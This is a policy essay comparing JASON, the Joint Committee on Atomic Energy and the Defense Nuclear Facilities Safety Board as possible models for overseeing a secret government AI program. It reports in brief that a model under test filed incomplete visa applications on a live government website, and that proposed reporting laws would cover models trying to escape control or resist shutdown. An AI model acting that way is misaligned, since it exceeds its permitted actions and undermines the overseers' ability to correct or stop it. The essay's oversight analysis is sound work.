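A plutonium pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, plans to make 80 new pits a year in New Mexico and South Carolina. One of its arguments for the new pits is that the plutonium in the old ones is aging. In a spending law for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered a JASON study of the question (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

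JASON had examined the subject twice before. In 2006 it concluded that most types of weapon had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. But in 2019 it wrote a two-page assessment that called for the country to restart pit production "expeditiously," and the NNSA used that assessment in part to justify its plans.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the unclassified summary of the new study, is dated March 25. Researchers had begun to see some effects of aging after 2010, but the members found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems observed did not cast doubt on present performance. They expected the government's laboratories to have updated estimates for each type of weapon by 2030. They also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were risky, and recommended that outside experts rigorously review such analyses before anyone relied on them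 for important decisions.

In the summary, however, JASON recommended setting up production capabilities that might be needed if aging caused trouble later, and did not tell the NNSA to stop. The NNSA could quote this recommendation to answer opponents of the new plants who quoted the finding about plutonium.

The NNSA nevertheless withheld the entire summary at first. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the pit program, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and received a copy with all the text blacked out. In July the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) pointed out that the two earlier studies had come with public summaries and asked whether the agency was suppressing science that conflicted with its program.

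The NNSA's public explanation for the redaction seems to be only a marking on the cover, which limits distribution to the agency and its contractors on the grounds of "Critical Technology." On August 7, about four and a half months after the date on the summary, the NNSA released the unredacted text. Its two pages of findings and research advice contain no weapon designs, so it is hard to see what technology the redaction was protecting, though the NNSA may have had a better, undisclosed reason. The agency has still withheld the full report. That decision is easier to defend, because a detailed comparison of particular weapons could well contain real secrets.

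The release did not settle the argument over the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production*, took the finding as evidence that the country does not urgently need new pits to replace old ones. Fretwell (2026) reports in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight* that the NNSA interprets the study differently. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, thought the study was most notable for how closely it matched earlier assessments, which makes the initial secrecy look even less necessary.

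The advocates succeeded partly because Congress had ordered the study in a public law, so people outside the government knew to expect a report and could complain when it did not appear. If an intelligence agency quietly commissioned a study of a secret AI model, outsiders would not know there was a summary to request.

### What JASON thought of AI in 2017

JASON has already advised the Pentagon on AI. In 2016 the Defense Department's research and engineering office asked it to explain the recent advances, how they related to artificial general intelligence, and what basic research the department should support. The office's specific questions included whether scientists had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would require, and whether people could trust AI agents to perform correctly and verify that they did.

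Members heard briefings on three days in June and July, from government officials and from researchers such as Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The briefings were all unclassified and came mostly from academics. None covered the Defense Department's own development programs.

The resulting report, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), became known for stating that to most computer scientists, the existential threats some people saw in AI seemed "at best uninformed." It had just quoted warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented the dismissal as JASON's own. JASON was describing the view of most computer scientists, but it gave no sign of disagreeing, and it added that no revolution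 was under way in general intelligence.

Almost ten years later, JASON's engineering judgments look much better than its forecast. It warned that deep neural networks, which learn patterns from data by adjusting millions of numbers, were weak on reliability, accountability and verification. With so many learned numbers, it argued, nobody could know how a network would respond to every possible input. In one example, a network correctly identified a picture of a panda. After researchers added a little carefully chosen noise, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network was 99.3 percent confident that it showed a gibbon. This problem is now more serious for people who test frontier models. JASON also saw that leading research increasingly required large datasets and many processors, which only big organizations could afford.

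JASON's forecast went wrong because the group expected AI to keep advancing one kind of task at a time. It therefore advised the Pentagon to keep spending on general intelligence modest. Yet the same report explains how to train a network to predict the next word in a sentence, which JASON presented as useful for translation and for answering questions. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that made this kind of training practical on a far larger scale. Companies combined the two to build general-purpose models that now write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject.

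The report also stated prematurely that policy, more than technology, was holding back self-driving cars. A later chapter listed snow, misleading lane markings and windblown garbage cans among the problems engineers had to handle.

Most of the AI researchers JASON consulted made the same mistake as JASON's own physicists. JASON quoted a panel of prominent AI scientists who had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. A group made up entirely of computer scientists might well have written a similar report. The briefers did include Russell, who had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

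The physicists did well at learning an unfamiliar technology quickly and working out why it might fail. They had less evidence for judging where the field was heading, and they seem to have deferred to the majority opinion within it. To review a classified program, they would need to examine the model itself, which nobody asked them to do in 2016. They would also need to work faster than they did on this report, which came out six months after the last briefing.

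### Who holds the contract

A fairly small contract funds JASON. The one MITRE won in March 2014 was worth $46.2 million by 2020, including extensions, or about $6.6 million a year, according to Levinson's calculation in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*.

The Pentagon had planned to award a new contract in March 2019. On March 28, two days before the old contract expired, it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for a single study instead, according to an official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019). This also hurt other agencies, because the open-ended contract had allowed them to commission their own studies.

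Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, had refused to renew his office's sponsorship of JASON. A Pentagon spokesperson told Defense News that the department's requirements had changed and that the decision made the most economic sense because the office now needed only one study. The office declined to discuss the decision with the Federation of American Scientists. No public evidence ties the cancellation to a particular report, and the official explanation could be true. An organization that depends on one office can lose its funding when that office loses interest, even if nobody objected to its work.

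Some people doubted that the government was losing much. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across just one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality." Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, thought cutting off access to cleared scientists was a problem, but also wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's work, whether it had been useful, and whether policymakers could understand it.

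The NNSA gave JASON a temporary contract in April. In May, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers urged the Pentagon to find the group a permanent sponsor. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make an arrangement with JASON, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, and expected a different Pentagon office to manage it. The law called for advice "on an ongoing basis," including on ways to defeat existential threats. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021, so the House added $3 million to cover the group's overhead.

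By that time the Energy Department had replaced the Pentagon as JASON's main source of funding. The NNSA had saved the group seven years before blacking out the plutonium summary, so an agency can value JASON's advice and still want to control who reads it.

MITRE, the only bidder, won the next contract in February 2021. HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists a ceiling of about $47 million, of which agencies had committed 98 percent by March 2026. The notice published that May began the search for a successor. The Pentagon said it would consider only federally funded research and development centers and similar university centers, because the work had to be unbiased.

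MITRE still manages JASON, under a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million that runs until February 28, 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). The period for placing orders under the 2021 contract was due to end on August 27, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new award. Unless the Pentagon has extended that period again, an agency that wanted JASON to study an AI model this winter would have to find another way to pay.

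### JASON and the five tests

JASON's individual members are about as independent as government advisers can be, but the group is less independent because it needs sponsors, and two Pentagon offices have dropped it since 2002. As with the FFRDCs, Congress could reduce this dependence by paying the group's overhead from a separate fund.

A more serious weakness is that JASON has no legal right to demand a document, visit a site or run a test, whatever clearances its members hold. Its plutonium study relied on information from the NNSA's own laboratories and on other official documents. The Energy Department has at times refused requests even from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has a statutory right of access. The managers of an AI program could brief JASON on their test results but deny it access to the model itself. JASON's members could object in their report, but the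 managers would decide who read it.

JASON could gain expertise in AI faster than most bodies because its members can invite whomever they like. They would have to find people who understand frontier models but have no stake in the companies that build them, and persuade those people to give up much of the summer. A few weeks may be enough to find a flaw in an argument, but monitoring a model through months of training would require a permanent staff, which JASON doesn't have.

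No general rule requires a sponsor to answer JASON's reports, let alone follow them. The 1995 study had influence because it arrived when a President was about to make a decision. If sponsors had to reply in writing, a report's influence would depend less on timing. Congress could also set a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary and have the full report sent directly to the relevant committees. If the 2024 spending law had included terms like these, the NNSA would have had much more trouble withholding the plutonium summary.

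None of this would change JASON's main limitation, which is that it answers the questions it receives. Officials running the program with the most to hide would be the least likely to request a study, and a sponsor can also ask the wrong question in good faith. In 2016 the Pentagon asked whether the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence had already happened, when it would have been more useful to ask what the department should do if they came soon. Dyson and his colleagues chose their own question in 1966, but only because an official carelessly made the remark where Dyson could hear it. They would have been less likely to hear such a remark from someone in a special access program. Congress can also put questions to JASON, as it did about plutonium, but its members would first have to know that a secret AI program existed and understand it well enough to ask about it.

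## A committee of Congress: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, unlike JASON, did not have to wait for a question. The law required the nuclear program to tell the committee's members what it was doing, and if they objected, they could write a new law.

The best argument for copying the Joint Committee is that the managers of a secret AI program would find it harder to ignore the people who approve their budget than a panel of scientists. Voters choose members of Congress, and nobody in the executive branch can dismiss them. Members also see secrets by virtue of their office, so they don't need security clearances that an agency could revoke. The Joint Committee had its own expert staff as well. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examined whether Congress should revive the model, notes that scholars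 have called the Joint Committee perhaps the most powerful committee in the nation's history.

### How the committee got its powers

Hardly any members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project while they were funding it. Officials hid its money in other agencies' budgets, and the chairmen of four committees got the requests approved. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee to oversee it. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members were torn between distaste for the new agency's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it.

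The committee had 18 members, nine from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the House and Senate. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed," which let members argue about a decision before officials had made it. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required all other agencies to supply any atomic energy information the committee requested.

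The Joint Committee had a staff of about 20, at a time when Congress limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could set its employees' salaries and borrow staff and facilities from the agencies it oversaw.

The committee gained control of spending later. At first the Commission had permanent legal authority to carry on its work, but from 1954 it needed new legislation for construction and land purchases, and from 1963 for everything it did. The same 18 members sent identical reports to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions of a bill, members of the committee met to settle the differences, which was necessary for only four of the annual bills between 1958 and 1977.

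The committee also relied on the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive decision by passing a resolution without the President's signature. From 1951, a plan to share restricted nuclear data with another country had to spend 30 days before the committee while Congress was in session. Later laws added other decisions, including some about classification and payments to contractors. The committee often got its way without a veto because the Commission preferred to settle objections beforehand.

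The committee took some years to use its position. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal described its first three years as relatively passive. It began to lead in late 1949, and its sharpest fights with the executive branch came between 1955 and 1958. An AI committee with the same powers might be just as slow to start, and in three years it could miss several generations of models.

### A reactor near Detroit

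One of those fights shows how the powers worked together. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers wrote in June that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. In August the Commission, chaired by Lewis Strauss, granted a construction permit anyway.

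A dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told members of Congress that the advisers had doubts. When the Joint Committee asked for the advisers' letter, the Commission offered it only if members would keep it confidential, and the members refused. Strauss, who also advised President Eisenhower, thought giving the committee certain information would compromise that role. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought Congress had to take part in the agencies' work.

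The committee then changed the law through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which gave the safety advisers a permanent legal role and made the Commission publish their reports on reactor applications, except for any classified passages. The Act also required a public hearing on each application. Strauss turned down another term in 1958. The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them at hearings that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency. McCone then worked closely with the committee, sometimes against the President's budget policy. The committee needed its powers over legislation and appointments to do much more than complain.

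The Supreme Court still allowed construction of the reactor to continue in 1961. Some of its fuel melted in an accident in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The committee's motives were mixed. Its Democrats had been promoting a bill for the government to build reactors itself, so they had reasons besides safety to dislike a private plant. The Price-Anderson Act limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident, because companies were reluctant to build reactors without that protection.

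### The safety record

The committee put much of its effort into expanding the nuclear program. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, then the committee's chairman, and his staff director, William Borden, lobbied for one, and President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead in January 1950. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service credited the committee with that decision, with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power.

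In the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the outside scientists wanted restraint and the elected overseers wanted speed, so Congress will not necessarily be the cautious party in AI. The bomb may have been the right choice, given what the Soviets were building. In 1953 Borden, who had by then left the staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance the next year, and the Energy Department did not void that decision until 2022.

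The committee also did some valuable safety work. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. The Commission played down the danger to the public. In 1957 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield held long public hearings at which scientists from inside and outside the government explained how fallout travels and what it does to the body. These hearings and others in 1959 gave critics a technical record to argue from.

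The committee did its best safety review in secret. In late 1960 members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. The committee warned the new Kennedy administration, and in 1962 the President ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. This is a very strong precedent for AI review, because people with access and technical help noticed a problem that the officials in charge had come to accept, and the government fixed it fairly quickly.

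Uranium miners got much less help. The Public Health Service began studying them in 1950, when doctors already had evidence from European mines that radioactive gas caused lung cancer. The Commission bought the ore but maintained that it had no authority over mine safety. The committee could have proposed giving it that authority at any time, but it did not hold its main hearings on miners' exposure until 1967. Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz announced a federal exposure limit just before they opened. Congress did not create a compensation program until 1990.

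In the 1970s, outside critics challenged reactor safety before the committee did. At a Commission proceeding that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined government experts and brought out the experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems. The committee held major hearings on reactor safety in 1973 and 1974.

The committee seems to have been most useful when a danger also threatened the nuclear program. A stolen bomb would have been a disaster for everyone who supported nuclear weapons, while making uranium mines safer would have raised the price of uranium. A committee that similarly supported an AI program would probably take the theft of model weights seriously, but it might be slower to act on test results that warranted a long delay.

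### Too close to the program

Green and Rosenthal, who subtitled their book *A Study in the Fusion of Government Power*, argued that the committee's "positive sense of mission" set it apart more than anything else. Its members wanted nuclear power to succeed, had definite plans for it, and worked with the Commission to carry them out. Green and Rosenthal thought the result was a hybrid of legislature and administration.

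Some members noticed this too. Craig Hosmer, a Republican representative, complained in 1960 that he and his colleagues had only a "shadowy and blurred" idea of which decisions were theirs and which were the Commission's. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 and learned both, but the committee's closeness to the Commission and the Pentagon shocked him. According to a press account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program.

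This is a serious problem for safety review, because overseers who helped design a program must question their own choices when they criticize it. The committee's monopoly on information made the problem worse, because if its 18 members overlooked a danger, legislators on other committees rarely knew enough to correct them.

Defenders can reply that only a committed patron gets full access. Officials are more candid with people who want their program to succeed, and may tell hostile overseers as little as the law allows. Strauss withheld information when relations were bad, and cooperation improved under McCone. Senator Arthur Vandenberg made a similar argument in 1945, when he said an earlier atomic energy committee should be kept small so that the military would be more willing to trust it with secrets.

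The reply is only partly convincing. Symington was a skeptic and still got the numbers, because he had joined a committee with a legal right to them. The dispute over the Detroit reactor also led to better safety rules than several years of friendlier relations had. Goodwill probably does help overseers learn about problems they wouldn't know to ask about, which could matter a lot in AI. But a committee that is told everything wastes that access if it is reluctant to slow the program down.

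Congress could try to get the Joint Committee's access without its patronage by assigning safety to one committee and the program's budget to another. The safety committee would then have less influence, since much of the Joint Committee's power came from its influence over spending. As a compromise, the safety committee could attach conditions to spending, such as a required test, without deciding how much the program gets.

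### Abolition and the lost veto

The committee's enthusiasm for nuclear power eventually led to its abolition. By the early 1970s, more members of Congress were worried about reactor safety, and critics objected that the Commission was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Dixie Lee Ray, who became the Commission's chair in 1973, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval and faced no consequences. In 1974 Congress split the Commission into a regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee oversight of nonmilitary nuclear energy. Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. Congress abolished the committee on August 5, 1977. Eleven years later, when Congress wanted an outside safety check on the nuclear weapons plants, it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board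 instead of another committee.

An AI committee could not have all the powers the Joint Committee had, because the Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country, and the House had overruled them by passing a resolution on its own. The Court held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the President.

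A committee therefore cannot stop a training run by voting against it. Waiting periods are still lawful, such as the Pentagon's 30-day wait before starting a special access program. Congress could require a classified AI program to notify a committee 30 days before training a model above a certain size or connecting one to a weapons network. If members objected, they could try to pass a law against it, but the President could veto the bill. In practice they would have to rely on threatening to cut the program's funding for the next year, which may be enough if the program needs a lot of money.

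The 9/11 Commission described congressional oversight of intelligence as "dysfunctional." It recommended either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. The Senate changed its committees in October 2004, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the changes did not include a joint committee. The intelligence bills that both chambers passed that month also left it out.

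No official explanation covers all of these votes. The most likely obstacle was that existing committees would have lost jurisdiction. The Senate's resolution called for a new appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, but the Senate never set it up. A better reason for doubt was that the old committee's power came partly from its early leaders and Cold War circumstances, so copying its statute might have produced a much weaker body.

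### What Congress can see now

Federal law still uses the phrase "fully and currently informed." Intelligence agencies must now keep the Senate and House intelligence committees, which Congress created in 1976 and 1977, informed to that standard, so the NSA or the CIA would probably have to tell them about an AI program. The armed services committees have a right to information about the Pentagon's secret programs, though officials can limit some details to the committees' leaders.

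In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. Developing an AI model is not legally a covert operation, but officials have stretched this practice to cover other programs before. After 2001 they told only a few legislators about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program, because secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff.

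A determined committee can do much better than this. The Senate intelligence committee's staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records for its study of the agency's detention and interrogation program. But the work took years, and the committee did not publish a summary until 2014, long after the program had ended. During the dispute over the study, CIA employees improperly searched files on computers set aside for the committee.

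Most members of Congress know far less about secret AI work than those on the committees do. In September 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Two days later a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the newest models could do, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups were writing about companies, which at least publish some of their test results.

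Congress also has few people who could understand what it is told. From 1972 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for members of both parties. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) blames House Speaker Newt Gingrich for closing the office and calls on Congress to rebuild it. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) also argues for rebuilding it, so that members don't have to rely on summaries from the people selling a technology. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has built up a technology team since 2019 that fills part of the gap.

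### The bills of 2026

Congress has been trying to learn more about AI companies, but none of its main proposals has become law so far. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, appeared on June 4. According to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026), it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

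The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the old duty to keep Congress informed. De Mooy writes that the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) that developers would have seven days to report an incident, and the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most dangerous ones. Reportable incidents could include a model trying to escape control or resist a shutdown.

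Such a duty would matter even more inside a secret program. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was free to publish this, but if a classified model did something similar, even Congress might not hear of it unless a law required someone to report it.

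*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger bills that had been proposed by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations to check the models, and OpenAI had backed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and most of it would take effect after 18 months.

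These bills are about companies. An NSA program would fit badly under a Commerce Department regulator, whose staff might have no need to know that the program existed. A bill meant to reach classified development would have to cover it explicitly and specify who has a right to see the work.

Several Democrats also want a committee for AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) covered Senator Ben Ray Luján's proposal in September. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a similar committee, which would hold hearings on national security concerns (Office of Senator Gallego). In a letter dated November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee that would complement the existing ones and help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Seeking a party advantage is normal politics, but it would be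 a poor start for a committee that needs both parties to trust it with secrets.

Senator Chris Van Hollen's plan is closer to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, proposes a bipartisan joint committee and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also calls for a joint panel, mainly because of the danger that AI will automate AI research. Deeks had already proposed one. These ideas have a better chance than they did a year ago because Democrats will control both chambers in January. But only a statute could oblige the executive branch to share secrets with a committee, and President Trump could veto it.

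In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) prefers a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government. It could probably agree on recommendations faster than a new committee. But such commissions usually close after they report, and a secret program needs oversight for as long as it runs.

### Judging the model

The Joint Committee had the best access of the models so far. A statute gave it the right to information from several agencies before decisions were final. An AI committee should have the same right, and every member should be able to bring at least one technically trained aide into any briefing, so that nobody ends up in Rockefeller's position. The intelligence and armed services committees should also keep their own access, so that one captured committee cannot hide a problem from the rest of Congress.

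Its independence is harder to judge. No President could dismiss the members, but they became attached to the program, and some had constituents who worked on it. Party loyalty is another risk. A committee led by the President's opponents would have a strong reason to look for failures, and that reason could disappear after the next election. The old rule that no more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to the same party would help somewhat.

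Even without its legislative veto, the committee would have had more influence than any purely advisory body could expect. It used its influence mostly to speed up the program. The statute for a new committee could at least make safety the committee's first duty and require it to hold a hearing whenever a classified program overruled its own testers.

The atomic committee's fallout hearings informed the public, but most of its important deliberations were secret. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, consider it a serious mistake that Schumer held much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. That work was ordinary policy and involved few secrets. The Constitution shields legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers,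 a secret history of the Vietnam War. Senate rules also let the intelligence committee vote to release classified information, with the full Senate deciding if the President objects. Members rarely disclose secrets in these ways, because an agency that feels betrayed may tell them less. A yearly unclassified report, required by law, would be less dramatic but probably more useful.

A congressional committee's main weakness as a safety reviewer is its lack of technical expertise. The Joint Committee's twenty staff members were a lot for a committee in 1946, but they relied on the Commission's own laboratories for much of their technical knowledge. Agnew, who helped them so much in Europe, came from one of those laboratories. Legislators are good at demanding answers and punishing officials who hide them. To find out whether a frontier model would behave safely, they would need engineers who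 could test it for months at a time, and Congress has never employed such a group.

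## A statutory safety board: the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has the kind of technical staff that Congress lacked. Its engineers work full-time on the safety of the government's nuclear weapons sites, and some have offices there. They hold security clearances, and the law entitles them to whatever information the Board considers necessary. The Board can follow the same building for decades, whereas JASON studies a question for a few weeks. The Board is also the only one of the four bodies that Congress created to review the safety of secret weapons work continuously, so its statute is a good starting point for anyone drafting a law for an AI review board. The past two years are also worth studying, because the Board has shrunk to one member and the Energy Department has begun refusing its requests.

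GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the board has about 110 employees, about 65 percent of them in technical jobs. They cover roughly 100 facilities at 10 Energy Department sites. Inspectors and other technical staff work on site at five: Hanford in Washington State, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Pantex in Texas, Savannah River in South Carolina, and the Oak Ridge and Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Engineers based elsewhere monitor the other five. At a secret AI laboratory, the equivalent would be a few engineers who have desks near the training team and can ask to see the logs on any day.

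### Why Congress wanted an adviser

During the Cold War, the Energy Department and its predecessors ran the weapons plants and oversaw their safety. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the lack of outside oversight for serious harm to workers, neighbors and the environment. By the late 1980s the Cold War was winding down, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made Congress less willing to trust the department's assurances that its plants were safe. GAO suggests that by creating an outside board, Congress may in effect have admitted that internal overseers would trade some safety for production.

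Under the law Congress passed in September 1988, the Energy Secretary continued to both run and regulate the nuclear weapons plants, and the Board could only advise. The law also says that nothing the Board does or fails to do in reviewing a new facility may delay its construction. Congress could have put the plants under an outside regulator such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed civilian reactors, but the plants were still supplying the arsenal and a regulator might have shut them down.

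GAO notes that the Board cannot write rules or impose penalties, but that Congress gave it several procedural powers so that officials could not easily dismiss its advice. In Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, a Seattle Times story, GAO director Nathan Anderson says the Board operates "with the power of persuasion." A President who wanted a secret AI program to move quickly would probably accept such an adviser much more readily than a regulator.

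### What the law provides

According to DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the President appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. They may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to either. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the President to consult.

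The board advises the Secretary on providing "adequate protection" of public health and safety, including that of workers. The statute doesn't define the phrase, but engineers can estimate the radiation dose an accident would cause and compare it with the department's guidelines. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent, so an AI board would have to agree on what counted as adequate before it could say whether a program had achieved it.

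The Board reviews the department's safety standards, examines the designs of new facilities, and investigates events and practices that could hurt people. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and hire up to 130 people. It can also set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, even when the answer is classified. For example, it can require the Secretary to explain why a faulty valve has not been replaced, but it cannot order the department to replace it.

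The Board may see any weapons information it needs for its work, but it has no role in the safety of atomic weapons themselves, and this exclusion has caused trouble. If a statute creating an AI board copied this division, the board could inspect a laboratory's security and procedures but not the model, and would miss most of the danger.

The department and its contractors must cooperate fully and give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. The U.S. Code (2017) lets the department refuse access to a particular person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The second ground is the ordinary need-to-know rule, which a reluctant official could use to contest a request.

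When the Board wants the department to change something important, it makes a formal recommendation. It sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version. The U.S. Code then requires the Board to publish the recommendation, without classified material, and give the public 30 days to comment. According to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation in whole or in part, and 90 days after accepting to send a plan for carrying it out.

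If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board can reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. The U.S. Code (2023) requires the Secretary to publish that decision and its reasoning, and to send both to the congressional committees that oversee and fund the department. When the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the President.

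### The tritium recommendation

In 2019 the Board took a dispute about tritium through all these steps. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, makes nuclear weapons more powerful. It decays fairly quickly, so workers at Savannah River must keep replenishing the supply in the weapons. The Board worried about a fire, explosion or similar accident that would release a lot of it at once. According to the Department of Energy (2020), the Board's recommendation was meant to prevent very high doses that could sicken or kill a significant number of people.

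The NNSA, the department's weapons agency, responded to the Board's draft on April 10, 2019, by describing improvements it was making. In *Recommendation 2019-X, Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities* (2019), the Board welcomed the improvements but did not think they removed the problem. It sent the final version, Recommendation 2019-2, on June 11. After a 45-day extension, the NNSA rejected it on the Secretary's behalf on September 10. Savannah River Site Watch's *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019) described this as the first rejection in the Board's history.

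The department briefed the Board on October 28. In its reply, DNFSB (2019) complained that the officials had repeated their September letter, offered no substantial new information, and "did not dispute our technical analysis." Two of the Board's three members, Jessie Roberson and Joyce Connery, voted to reaffirm the recommendation, while the chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against. The Board published their vote sheets. On January 3, 2020, the NNSA rejected the recommendation again, just within the 30-day limit. The department's final decision appeared in the Federal Register on June 11, exactly a year after the Board made the recommendation.

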